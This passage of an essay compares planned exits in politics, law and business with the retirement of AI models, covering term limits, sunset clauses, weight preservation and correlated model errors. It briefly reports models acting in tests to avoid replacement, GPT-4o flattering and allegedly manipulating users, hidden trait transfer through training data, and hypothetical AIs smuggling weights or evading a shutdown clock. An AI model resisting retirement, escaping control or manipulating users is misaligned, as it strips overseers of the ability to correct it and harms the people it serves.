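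On Jefferson's principle, longer lives would lengthen a constitution's term. If nobody died, the first constitution would stand for ever, even if newcomers came to outnumber the people who had agreed to it.

Jefferson expected the objection that each generation can simply repeal laws it dislikes. He answered that factions, bribery and unequal representation keep majorities from getting their way, so a law of limited duration is "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal". Suppose two chambers and a president must all agree to renew or repeal a law, and each independently has a 60% chance of wanting to end a useless one. They would repeal it 22% of the time, but if it expired unless renewed, it would end 94% of the time. Automatic expiry would also end more good laws. If each of the three has a 90% chance of supporting a useful law, they would almost never repeal it, but it would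 have a 27% chance of expiring.

In his reply of February 1790, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison wrote that the obstacles that keep oppressive laws from being repealed could also block the renewal of laws needed to prevent anarchy. Most property rights depend on laws, so each deadline would set off a struggle between people who wanted the old rules back and people who wanted new ones. Property would lose value as the date approached, and the uncertainty would favour shrewd speculators over steady workers. A government that needed regular renewal might also encourage new factions, or lapse with nothing to replace it.

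Madison also thought that the dead can have a fair claim on the living, because the living inherit improvements as well as debts. A debt incurred to repel an invader, for example, benefits people not yet born. He preferred to treat people as consenting to old laws unless they objected, and noted that majority rule depends on the same kind of tacit consent. He still liked the principle that one generation cannot bind another, because it could restrain the living from imposing unjust burdens on their successors, and he would have been glad to see Congress announce it.

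### How long constitutions last

No country adopted Jefferson's 19-year term for constitutions, but the typical constitution has lasted about that long. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton identified 792 constitutional systems in independent states since 1789, of which 192 were still in force. They estimated that half of all constitutions end within 18 years and that 19% last 50 years. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, reports that only half last more than 19 years.

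The match with Jefferson's figure looks coincidental. He based it on how quickly voters die, whereas these constitutions were more likely to fall after coups, lost wars and slides into authoritarian rule. The constitutions' lifespans also varied too much between regions for mortality to explain them, from about 10 years in Africa to 32 in Western Europe.

Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions last much longer if they are easy to amend. A constitution had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years if its estimated chance of amendment was one standard deviation above average, and a 13% chance if it was one standard deviation below. Amendment therefore seems to substitute for replacement, though it changes less. Across 92 features of the texts, new constitutions correlated with their predecessors at 0.53, while amended ones correlated with their earlier versions at 0.98. A country that relies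 on amendment keeps most of its constitution, including most of the errors, unless it amends often.

### Term limits for governors and mayors

A term limit sets a planned exit for a politician. The American president and over two-thirds of state governors face one (Smart and Sturm 2013). The usual argument for limits is that incumbents win through name recognition, donors and favours as well as merit, so voters alone won't remove enough of the bad ones. The objection is that a limit removes politicians' reason to please voters and wastes the experience they gained in office.

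In *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?* (1995), Besley and Case measured how term limits affect incentives by comparing American governors who could run again with those who could not, from 1950 to 1986. Among Democrats, taxes and spending were higher under governors in their final term, and state incomes were lower when the limit applied. In 2003, Besley and Case added data up to the mid-1990s and found that the effect had gradually disappeared. They suspected that an unmeasured factor was responsible.

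Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, proposed an explanation. Most term-limited governors in the 1950s could serve only one term, so they had never faced re-election. Between 1965 and 1992, fourteen states switched from one-term to two-term limits. A term-limited governor in those states was now someone whom voters had already judged and kept. Alt and colleagues compared the three kinds of governor within these fourteen states from 1950 to 2000, allowing for national changes and each state's own trend:

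| Compared with governors limited to a single term | First term, could run again | Second and final term |
|---|---|---|
| State spending per person | −5% | −4% |
| State taxes per person | −4% | −3% |
| Cost of state borrowing, in hundredths of a percentage point | −6 | −7 |
| Yearly economic growth, in percentage points | +0.7 | +0.5 |

The first column of results shows the effect of wanting re-election, since these governors had survived no more elections than the single-term ones. The second shows the effect of having won re-election, because neither group could run again. Winning can matter because voters weed out the incompetent or because governors learn on the job, and the data can't separate the two. The last growth figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and some voters would dispute that low spending is good performance. The two effects are about the same size, so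 they offset each other once limits applied only to second terms, when the governors who had lost their incentive were also the more competent ones. This is why the difference that Besley and Case had measured vanished.

The theory behind the comparison weighs against term limits. Suppose half of all candidates are competent. A competent governor always succeeds with effort and succeeds 60% of the time without it, while an incompetent one always fails. Under a one-term limit nobody makes the effort, so 30% of terms succeed. Under a two-term limit, competent governors work hard in their first term, win re-election and make no effort in their second, so about 53% of terms succeed in the long run. Without limits, voters eventually find a competent governor, who keeps working to keep the job. Term limits do only harm in this example because voters always dismiss a governor who fails. The case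 for limits is that voters often re-elect governors who fail.

Term limits can also help voters identify self-interested politicians. A self-interested politician who badly wants re-election will behave like a public-spirited one until it is safe to stop, so voters can't tell the two apart. In *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability*, Smart and Sturm showed in a model that a limit makes office less valuable, which can lead self-interested politicians to reveal themselves in their first term, when voters can still remove them. Under some conditions, a two-term limit then leaves voters better off.

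From the 2000 elections, Brazil allowed mayors to run for a second consecutive term. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending auditors to check their accounts and whether roads had been built and school lunches provided. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) uses the reports on 476 municipalities to calculate the share of audited money that went on rigged contracts, diverted funds and inflated invoices. The share was 5.5% under first-term mayors and 7.4% under second-term mayors, who could not immediately run again. After accounting for other differences, first-term mayors misappropriated 27% less.

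The lottery chose which towns to audit, but not which mayors were in their second term. Ferraz and Finan compared towns where the incumbent had barely won in 2000 with towns where the incumbent had barely lost. They also compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election. The gap in corruption remained in both comparisons. They could not fully rule out that mayors learn to steal. But first- and second-term mayors differed little where there were local media or a public prosecutor, while the gap was about nine percentage points in towns without local media. Learning alone would not explain this. The wish for re-election seems to have been the main restraint on mayors who had no other local oversight.

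### Rulers who removed their own limits

Presidential term limits tend to fail in the countries where they would matter most. Brazil's 1934 constitution would have prevented Getúlio Vargas from being re-elected in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. When legislatures in Peru and Venezuela would not amend the constitution, Alberto Fujimori and Hugo Chávez each oversaw a new one, in 1993 and 1999 respectively, that allowed him to stay in power longer. Presidents of Argentina, Brazil and Colombia obtained amendments instead, and Elkins and colleagues count those three constitutions as having survived. An easily amended constitution can therefore survive a ruler who wants to stay in power, partly because the term limit that would have removed him can be dropped.

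Legislatures have continued to remove presidential term limits. In 2018 China's legislature voted by 2,958 to 2 to abolish the two-term limit on the presidency. In July 2025 El Salvador's assembly, which President Nayib Bukele's party controlled, approved indefinite re-election by 57 votes to 3. A term limit meets Popper's criterion, that people can remove a ruler without bloodshed, only if someone other than the ruler can enforce it.

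Elkins and colleagues cite Mexico as the case where a term limit held. Its 1917 constitution allows presidents one term, and they attribute the rule's survival to the document's great legitimacy. Congress did loosen the rule in the 1920s so that the former president Álvaro Obregón could return. He won the 1928 election but was assassinated before taking office, and Congress then restored the ban. For most of the 20th century, outgoing presidents in effect chose their successors, and one party held the presidency for seven decades until 2000. A new president from the same party every six years resembles the toy model's case of entrants who copy incumbents.

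### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law or public body on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and about 35 other states copied it within a few years, though roughly a dozen later dropped or suspended theirs. Texas, which adopted its law in 1977, has one of the most active systems.

The Sunset Advisory Commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, reviews most Texas state agencies every twelve years. The agency first submits a self-assessment. The commission's staff then spend months examining whether the state still needs the agency and what it does badly, and publish a report. The commission holds hearings and votes on recommendations, and the legislature considers a bill to continue the agency. If no bill passes, the agency has a year to wind up its affairs.

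The legislature has abolished around 40 agencies outright in more than 500 reviews and merged about 50 more into other bodies. Roughly four in five reviews have left the agency in place. Most of the abolished agencies were small. The renewal bills have a bigger effect because they usually change how an agency works, so in practice the threat of replacement leads to revision.

Merging an agency into another can leave its program in place. In 2025 Texas abolished its Lottery Commission after a scandal over a group that had bought nearly every possible number combination to win a $95 million jackpot. The lottery passed to the state's licensing department, with another review due by 2027. The scandal probably did more to end the commission than its scheduled review did, although the review gave legislators a convenient time to act.

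The Texas system has also produced the struggles that Madison feared. In 2017 the state's lieutenant governor held up a bill to renew several agencies, including the one that licenses doctors, to force a special session on unrelated matters. In 2019 the plumbing board was not renewed because of a dispute over moving it to another department, and the governor used emergency powers to keep it operating. Anyone who can block a renewal gains bargaining power, even if they have no complaint against the agency.

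Legislatures outside such systems often renew temporary laws with little examination. Britain passed its Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings of November 1974, and kept it or its successors in force for 26 years, until a permanent law replaced them. In December 2014 the US Congress renewed about 50 expired tax breaks in a single package, backdated to January, and they expired again at the end of the month. Some were supposed to encourage investment, but backdating them couldn't influence investments that companies had already made.

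Several things make scrutiny at renewal unlikely. Laws expire together and legislators have little time, so legislators bundle renewals or attach them to bills that must pass. The people who benefit from a law have organised to defend it by then, as Olson would have predicted. After a few years the law also feels like part of the status quo, so letting it lapse feels like taking something away. Most sunset clauses don't require a staff review like the one in Texas, so legislators may have no better information than when they first voted.

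Legislators sometimes set expiry dates for reasons unrelated to review. The American tax cuts of 2017 lowered rates for most individual taxpayers only until the end of 2025, because budget rules restricted laws that would add to the deficit after ten years. In July 2025 Congress made most of these cuts permanent. Conventional estimates put the cost at more than three trillion dollars over a decade, but the Senate's leaders used a baseline that assumed the cuts would continue anyway, so the extension appeared to cost nothing. Larger health insurance subsidies, which a Democratic Congress had also made temporary, lapsed five months later after a long government shutdown over them. Expiry forced a decision in both cases, but the majority's preferences determined the outcomes, rather than an assessment of which policy had worked.

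### Institutions that never die

Jefferson's list of things the living might undo included lands given in perpetuity to churches, hospitals and colleges. English kings had faced this problem five centuries earlier. Under feudal law, a lord collected a payment when a tenant's heir inherited, controlled the estate while an heir was a child, and recovered the land if there was no heir. A monastery never died, so lords permanently lost this income when a tenant gave it land. Lawyers called such ownership mortmain, or "dead hand".

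In 1279 Edward I's Statute of Mortmain prohibited gifts of land to the church. The Crown soon began to sell exemptions, and the church continued to gain land, though more slowly. The statute did not affect land that monasteries already owned. They kept it until Henry VIII dissolved them between 1536 and 1540, which was not a planned exit.

English judges later limited how long private owners could control property after their deaths. Under their rule against perpetuities, which dates from a case of 1682, a gift fails unless it is certain that anyone who becomes fully entitled to it will do so within 21 years of the death of some person alive when the gift was made. For example, a man can leave a house to his daughter for life and then to the first of her children to reach 21, because any such child must reach that age within 21 years of her death. If he leaves the house to his first descendant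 to become a doctor, the gift fails, because that might happen in 300 years. A lawyer can usually make a family trust last about a century by naming babies among the people whose lives count.

Many American states have abolished the rule against perpetuities, which limits how long a trust can last, and more than half now allow trusts that last for centuries or indefinitely. In 1986 Congress taxed gifts that skip a generation but exempted a fixed sum for each donor, and a trust that never ended could keep the exempt money out of the tax for ever. States competed to attract these trusts. Delaware abolished the rule for most trust property in 1995, and Florida raised its limit from 360 years to 1,000 in 2022. Robert Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach estimated that about $100 billion had moved to states without the rule by 2003. Each state had a reason to drop the rule even if the country as a whole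 would have been better off keeping it.

Company charters once had expiry dates too. Parliament renewed the East India Company's charter about every twenty years and usually took something away each time. In 1813 the company lost its monopoly of trade with India, except in tea, and in 1833 it lost its monopoly of the China trade. The expiry date worked much as Jefferson hoped, because merchants who wanted to compete with the company only had to block an unconditional renewal.

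The first Bank of the United States had a twenty-year charter from 1791, and Congress let it lapse in 1811 by a single vote in each chamber. War with Britain followed the next year, and the government struggled to borrow and move money. Congress chartered a second bank in 1816, also for twenty years. Madison was president throughout. He had opposed the first bank as unconstitutional, but by 1815 he considered that question settled because Congress, the courts and the public had accepted the bank for so long, an argument from tacit assent that he had made before. The second charter expired in 1836 after President Andrew Jackson vetoed its renewal. By the early twentieth century, most American states allowed ordinary companies to incorporate without an end date.

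### Planned exit and exit on failure

Bankruptcy and election defeat remove incumbents for poor results, so they depend on someone noticing those results. Ferraz and Finan (2006), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, estimated that publishing the Brazilian audits reduced mayors' chances of re-election by about 20%, and by more in towns with a radio station. Without the audits, many voters would not have known about the corruption. Planned exits, such as a professor's retirement at a compulsory age or an AI model's retirement on a date its company has announced, don't require this information because their timing is set in advance.

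Planned exits, however, remove good incumbents along with bad ones. The University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government makes this objection to term limits. As in the toy model, planned exit reduces error on average only if newcomers are wrong less often than the people they replace, for example because incumbents get worse with time. Jones and Olken found no sign of such a decline in rulers' economic records.

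Planned exit is most useful when the worst incumbents are also the hardest to remove. Suppose one ruler in twenty is disastrous and stays for 30 years by silencing the courts and newspapers that might bring him down. The other nineteen leave after eight years on average. The country then spends about 16% of its time under disastrous rulers, though only 5% of rulers are disastrous. An eight-year limit that everyone obeys cuts their share of the time to 5%. If half of the disastrous rulers scrap the limit, as Vargas did, the share falls only to 11%.

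A fixed exit date also changes behaviour before it arrives. It gives an organisation time to train successors and record what the departing members know, which a sudden bankruptcy or death does not. It also gives a mayor limited to two terms less reason to respond to voters in the second, because she cannot run again.

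## How AI systems are retired, and what survives

AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI also plan retirements, withdrawing older language models every few months and usually announcing the date in advance. A retiring professor is one person leaving one post, but a model is a file of learned numbers, called weights, and thousands of copies can run at once. "The model has retired" can therefore describe several quite different events.

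### Five ways for software to end

| What ends | What is left | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| One running copy (an instance), for example when a conversation closes | The weights and all the other copies | Yes, by starting another copy, though it won't know what the first one was doing |
| An agent's stored memory | The weights, without anything the agent had noted down on the job | Only from a backup |
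| Public access to a model | The weights, on the company's disks | Yes, if the company kept them |
| The weights | The data, code and people that produced them | Hardly, since training again gives a similar model but not the same one |
| The line of successors | Whatever other developers copied or learned from it | Yes, if someone takes up the work again |

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3, its model from March 2024, on 5 January 2026, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, but did not withdraw it completely. Paying users could still select it on the company's website, and developers could request access through the API, the interface through which other software calls a model. Anthropic also gave it a newsletter, planned weekly essays for at least three months, and had staff check each essay before posting it. Anthropic has kept the model's weights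 and recommends Opus 4.8 as its replacement.

Exit corrects errors by taking influence away from whoever makes them. Withdrawing an AI model from service does this, and Google's evolutionary search retired its old networks in much the same way. Deleting the withdrawn model's weights adds little, unless someone would otherwise bring it back. Stopping a single instance doesn't correct errors, because the next instance runs on the same weights and makes the same mistakes. This is the extreme case of the toy model's entrants who copy incumbents.

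### Notice periods and reasons

In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. On 30 September 2026 it told developers that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it did so on 30 November, fourteen months after releasing the model. Opus 4.1 had lasted exactly a year. If models last fourteen months on average, their annual turnover is about 86%, compared with 6.7% for listed North American companies.

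OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice before it retires its main models, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or legal concerns require a faster shutdown. But on 14 October 2026 it gave only three months' notice that the remaining versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, and it did not explain the shorter period on its deprecations page. A developer complained on OpenAI's forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the versions that customers have trained further for their own purposes.

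Anthropic retires models to free computing capacity for new ones, because the cost of serving models grows roughly in proportion to their number. OpenAI says that retirement lets it concentrate on the models most people use. Neither company gives error as its main reason. Each decides for itself when to retire a model, usually when it has a successor to promote. Retirement therefore differs from bankruptcy, which follows from failure, and from a term limit, which an outsider such as a court might enforce.

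Companies that resell access to a model can keep it available after its developer withdraws it. Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 from its own platforms on 15 June 2026, but Databricks' *Retired models policy* gave its customers until 9 October. Databricks also announced that from 19 November it would automatically pass requests for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A program that depended on the old model would then get answers from the new one, even if nobody had changed the program.

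Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic also committed to interviewing each model before retirement, recording its preferences and writing a report on its deployment, but it did not promise to act on those preferences. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview procedure and more help for users who would miss it, and Anthropic then provided both. The access Anthropic later gave to Opus 3 goes beyond these commitments, but it has not promised the same for other models.

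The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *On model weight preservation* that a company may one day need to shut down a model that has become dangerous, for example because it can help to build biological weapons. Keeping its weights could then be reckless, since a thief might steal them or an AI might smuggle them out. This risk is small for an ordinary outdated model, and an archive of its weights is useful, but archiving a dangerous model preserves the threat that the shutdown was meant to end. A promise to keep the weights of every model is therefore hard to defend.

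### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI's GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, as Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates. It left in stages:

| Date | What ended | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Most users' access through ChatGPT, when GPT-5 replaced it as the default | The API; within five days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users |
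| 13 February 2026 | The option to choose it in ChatGPT | Business customers' custom chatbots, and the API |
| 17 February 2026 | The API version that followed ChatGPT's own | Fixed versions from 2024 |
| 3 April 2026 | Business customers' custom chatbots | Fixed versions from 2024 |
| 23 October 2026 | The first version, from May 2024 | Versions from August and November 2024 |
| 14 January 2027 (planned) | The last two versions in the API | Perhaps private capacity for some customers, and the weights if OpenAI keeps them |

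OpenAI never released a frozen copy of the later version that most protesters had been using, so that version was gone while older ones were still running.

OpenAI (2026) justified the February retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026) pointed out that 0.1% of 800 million users is still 800,000 people. According to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, petitioners also objected that ChatGPT had been steering people to GPT-5 by default and that free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all. The objection was fair, because a company that decides which model people see first also influences the usage figures it later cites to justify retirement.

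By 11 October 2026 the main petition had 23,930 signatures. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the first wave of protest in August 2025. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work, and about 27% expressed emotional attachment to it. The posts were all in English and came from only 381 accounts over nine days, so they show what the most vocal users felt, not how common those feelings were. Some users had built working routines around the model's quirks and lost that work even though the replacement was more capable.

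GPT-4o may have been a mistaken incumbent. In April 2025 an update made it flatter users and endorse plainly bad decisions, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Families have since sued the company, alleging that the model manipulated people in long conversations. Some of those people later killed themselves. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one critic's argument that users' campaign to keep the model was itself evidence of a fault, because the model was so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. That argument would also count against good tools, since people protest when companies discontinue those too. But a chatbot, unlike a failing steelworks that needs lobbyists, already talks every day to the people who would have to accept its retirement.

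User protests saved the model in August 2025 but not in February 2026. After the first rescue, users had some reason to expect a second, as the managers in Kornai's Hungary did. Users' demands have since shrunk. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights, or at least to promise not to delete them. 量子位 reported no reply.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

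OpenAI could not have retired GPT-4o if it had published the weights. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers by refusing requests. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can download them, run the model offline, alter it and pass it on. The company can delete its own copy and ask others to do the same, but it can't check that they did. If a thousand people have downloaded a model and each independently has a 99% chance of deleting it when asked, the chance that every copy disappears is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000.

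The coalition asked for the Apache 2.0 licence, whose permissions are irrevocable, so OpenAI would also have had no legal way to recall the model. The coalition argued that releasing it was safe because OpenAI's own assessment had rated GPT-4o a low risk for cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous action. But the same assessment rated it a medium risk for persuasion, which is closer to what the lawsuits are about.

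Nobody can force an open model out of use once it is released, but it can lose influence as people move to better ones. An order with many open models therefore has to correct errors through this shift in use.

### Are successors real entrants?

Turnover corrects little if each new model repeats the last one's mistakes. A model's successor usually comes from the same company, which builds and tests it with much of the same data, similar methods and many of the same people. It may also be trained on its predecessor's output. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. People still review that code, but a mistaken assumption in the software that trains or tests models could pass from one generation to the next without anyone choosing to keep it.

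Some traits pass on because people ask for them. OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's defenders had directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Protesters called the successors cold and robotic, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a comparison of GPT generations, attributed the difference to something other than empathy. In its retirement interviews, Anthropic asks models what they would like for future ones. So far it has promised only to record the answers. If it acted on them, models would have some say in choosing their successors, as incumbents did in Mexico's ruling party.

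Traits can also pass from one model to another without anyone noticing. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls, had it write only sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on those numbers. The second model's chance of naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from about 12% to over 60%. The effect depended on both models starting from the same or nearly the same base model, so it may matter more within a company's family of models than between rivals.

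**Measuring shared errors.** Two models can agree often just because both are usually right, so researchers correct for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. A common measure is:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models agree on a question when both get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose an old model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong and its replacement gets 100 wrong. If their errors were unrelated, they would both fail on about 20 questions and agree on 74% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). If they instead both fail on 70, they agree on 84%, and κ is (0.84 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74), or 0.38, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. The replacement has removed 130 errors and added 30, but 70 of its 100 errors are ones the old model also made.

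In 2025 Shashwat Goel and colleagues used a refined version of this measure, which counts two models as sharing an error only if they make the same mistake. They found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble its own. In the example, if the judge shares 50 of the 70 inherited errors, it may mark those 50 as correct, and the developers will think the new model is wrong 50 times instead of 100.

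Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared more than 350 models in the same year. On one set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, models that picked a wrong answer at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even across companies. Switching to a rival supplier may therefore bring in less new judgement than the number of companies suggests.

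These figures may overstate how much the models share. Some test questions are unclear or have a wrong official answer, so good models will be marked wrong together for correct answers. Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, contain an error. For a model that scores 90%, faulty questions could account for much of the remaining 10%. Neither study set out to compare retired models with their replacements. But successive models from one company share a maker and often a design, the two features associated with greater similarity, so they are probably at least as alike as rival models.

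Retiring AI systems probably corrects some mistakes better than others. Each generation removes many of the mistakes that more data or computing power can fix, but mistakes that come from data the systems share, or from graders who make the same mistakes, can survive any number of retirements.

### Proposals for a built-in end

Gibson (2023), in *Synthesizing Methuselah*, asks whether designers should limit the lifespan of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that is conscious and matters morally as much as a person does. Its software would not age, and it could move to new hardware when the old wore out. But designers could program it to shut down irreversibly after a set time or number of operations.

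Gibson thinks the best reason for giving an AGI a fixed shutdown date is the danger of an ageless dictator. Death has ended many tyrannies, and a shutdown date would at least limit how long an artificial one could last. But he opposes the idea. If causing someone's premature death is wrong, he argues, imposing death on a being that need not die at all is worse. He doubts that an AGI would suffer from the boredom or endless procrastination that might make endless life a harm. He also argues that making only some AGIs mortal would be unjust to them. The benefits of a shutdown date would go mainly to humans, and he doesn't think they justify the harm to the AGI.

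Gibson's conclusion depends on the moral status he assumes AGI has. For a system without interests, only the argument from prudence remains, and he admits that the safeguard is imperfect even then. The AGI might remove the clock, copy itself before the clock runs out or build ageless successors. The clock would also stop a good AGI.

Archiving the weights complicates both sides of his argument. It makes a shutdown more like an indefinite suspension than a death, so the shutdown harms the system less, but it also lets whoever holds the archive restart the dictator.

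Bardo's *The Mortality Thesis*, a draft specification for software agents that trade in decentralised finance, takes the opposite view and puts the burden of proof on anyone who designs agents to run for ever. Each agent has three "mortality clocks", which track its money, the quality of its predictions and a random risk of ending. The system multiplies the three scores, so an agent dies when any of them reaches zero. A successor inherits at most 2,048 compressed items of knowledge, a limit intended to make it learn general lessons rather than memorise its predecessor's experience.

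Bardo argues for making the moment of death uncertain because a known end can destroy cooperation. Suppose two agents each earn 3 a round if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, while a lone cheat earns 5 and its victim nothing. If both know that round 100 is the last, each does better by cheating in that round, because nobody can punish it afterwards. Since both will cheat in round 100 anyway, neither has a reason to cooperate in round 99, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Suppose instead that another round follows with probability δ, and that each agent stops cooperating for good once the other has cheated. The expected total is then 3/(1 − δ) from cooperating and 5 + δ/(1 − δ) from cheating, so cooperating earns at least as much if δ is at least one half.

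The argument is sound, and it fits the Brazilian mayors who stole more in their final term. But it supports random lifespans over fixed ones, not over endless ones, because an agent that never ends has a δ of 1 and the most to lose by cheating. The appeal to biology is weaker. Bardo claims that evolution has never produced an immortal organism, but Gibson mentions a jellyfish that can return to an earlier stage of life, perhaps indefinitely. By-product theories of ageing also count against the idea that evolution selected for death. The specification sets out an argument and a plan but does not test whether mortal agents correct more errors than ageless ones.

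Fixed lifespans would also cause a loss of knowledge, and an archive prevents only some of it. Anthropic lists researchers' loss of access among the drawbacks of retirement. Wu's study of the GPT-4o protest, for example, used GPT-4o mini to classify more than 60,000 posts, and OpenAI plans to shut that model down too in January 2027. After that, outside researchers may be unable to repeat the classification with the same model, even if OpenAI keeps the weights.

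The most uncertain objection to retiring AI systems is that it may harm the systems' own interests. Anthropic calls the risk to model welfare the most speculative of its reasons for preserving weights. In tests, some models have acted to avoid replacement, so developers have a safety reason to handle retirement carefully whether or not models have interests. The interviews are weak evidence about those interests because, as Anthropic admits, the setting can influence what a model says about itself. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on digital minds, calls the archive a good precedent but argues that it probably does little for the models directly. Archiving is cheap enough to justify even if the chance that models have interests is small. Keeping every model in service would be harder to justify on those grounds, because the cost grows with each model.

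## Whether an ageless agent can revise itself instead of being replaced

Karl Popper thought that people can correct a mistake without dying from it. An animal that misjudges a predator dies with its mistake, but a scientist can write a theory down, attack it and discard it. Popper (1968) wrote in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject* that scientists try to let their false theories "die in their stead". He had made the same point in a 1953 lecture, which became the first chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations* (Popper, 1962).

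This works because theories exist outside people's heads. Popper imagined a disaster that destroys every machine along with everyone's skill in making and using machines. He thought people could eventually rebuild if the libraries survived, but he expected no recovery for many millennia if the libraries were destroyed too. The books would preserve errors as well as truths, so people would still need to criticise them.

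An ageless agent does not wear out or die by itself, though someone can shut it down. It would have to do through criticism what other orders do partly through exit. When a newcomer takes an incumbent's place, up to five things happen:

- A mistaken belief leaves with the person who held it.
- The newcomer has no stake in the old belief, such as a reputation built on it.
- The newcomer may still learn quickly.
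- The newcomer starts from different assumptions, and perhaps different goals.
- Other people who had kept away from a powerful incumbent may now come forward.

### Hypotheses with no chance

Suppose an agent gives a hypothesis odds of one to a million, then makes observations that are each ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, every observation multiplies the odds by ten. After six observations the odds are even, and after nine they are a thousand to one. If the agent starts with a probability of zero, no number of observations will raise it, because ten times zero is zero.

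Agelessness helps in the first case. If such an observation came only once a decade, the odds would take sixty years to become even. That is longer than most careers, and a successor who didn't trust the old records would have to start again.

A hypothesis that nobody has thought of is effectively ruled out until someone thinks of it, because updating on evidence can't produce new hypotheses. Reserving some probability for "something else" helps less than one might hope, since "something else" makes no predictions that the evidence could support.

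In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a condition under which two people who start with different opinions and see the same evidence will come to agree. Call their opinions about a whole future sequence of events P and Q. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* states it, P must give positive probability to every event that Q does. Then, with probability one according to Q, P's forecasts of the entire remaining future converge to Q's. If the condition holds in both directions, both people expect to agree. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe this two-way condition as agreement on which events are possible.

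The condition is stricter than it sounds. Suppose Ann is certain that a coin lands heads 50% of the time and Bo is certain that it lands heads 60% of the time. Both think any finite run of tosses is possible, but Ann is sure that the share of heads will settle at one half in the long run, and Bo gives that no chance. They can watch the same coin forever without agreeing about the next toss. If Bo instead gives Ann's view a one-in-a-million chance and the coin is fair, he will typically consider the two views equally likely after about 680 tosses.

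*Compatible Measures and Merging* shows that a weaker kind of agreement, in which only forecasts for the near future need to become close, can occur in many cases where the Blackwell–Dubins condition fails. For example, Cy thinks that every long-run share of heads between 0 and 1 is equally likely. He therefore assigns zero probability to a share of exactly one half, as Bo did at first. But after *n* tosses with *h* heads, his probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which approaches one half if the coin is fair. This happens because Cy, unlike Bo, had spread some probability over values close to the truth.

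An ageless agent with opinions like Cy's hardly needs a successor to correct its forecasts, but one with opinions like Bo's does and may never notice, because its assumptions allow for everything it sees. A population with turnover is safer. If it has 1,000 members and replaces 3% of them a year, and one newcomer in fifty takes seriously the hypothesis Bo neglects, such a newcomer arrives about every 20 months. A single agent could imitate this by running copies that start from different assumptions and comparing their forecasts, provided the copies really differ.

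Both kinds of convergence also assume that everyone sees the same evidence. An agent that chooses what to read, or learns mostly from its own output, might become steadily more certain without becoming more accurate.

### Letting go of an earlier answer

In 1985 Intel was losing money on memory chips, the product it had built its business on. Andrew Grove, then its president, recalled in *Only the Paranoid Survive* (1996) that he asked the chief executive, Gordon Moore, what a new boss would do if the board threw them out. Moore said he would get out of memory chips. Grove suggested they walk out the door, come back in and do it themselves. They did, and Intel concentrated on microprocessors.

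Grove and Moore had known the facts for some time. Imagining their own replacement let them set aside their stake in the old business when they looked at those facts. Thousands of employees still lost their jobs in the change, so the company revised its strategy partly by replacing its members.

Language models have no career to protect, yet they can be worse at correcting their own errors than other people's. Ken Tsui tested this in 2025 by putting identical errors either in a user's message or in what appeared to be the model's own unfinished answer. Across 14 models, the correction rate averaged 64.5% lower when the error seemed to be the model's own. At that average, a model that corrected 80 of 100 errors in a user's message would correct about 28 of its own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference, so the models could often correct the mistake but didn't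 start to. Tsui thought the training data might explain this, because people rarely write out a mistake and then its correction.

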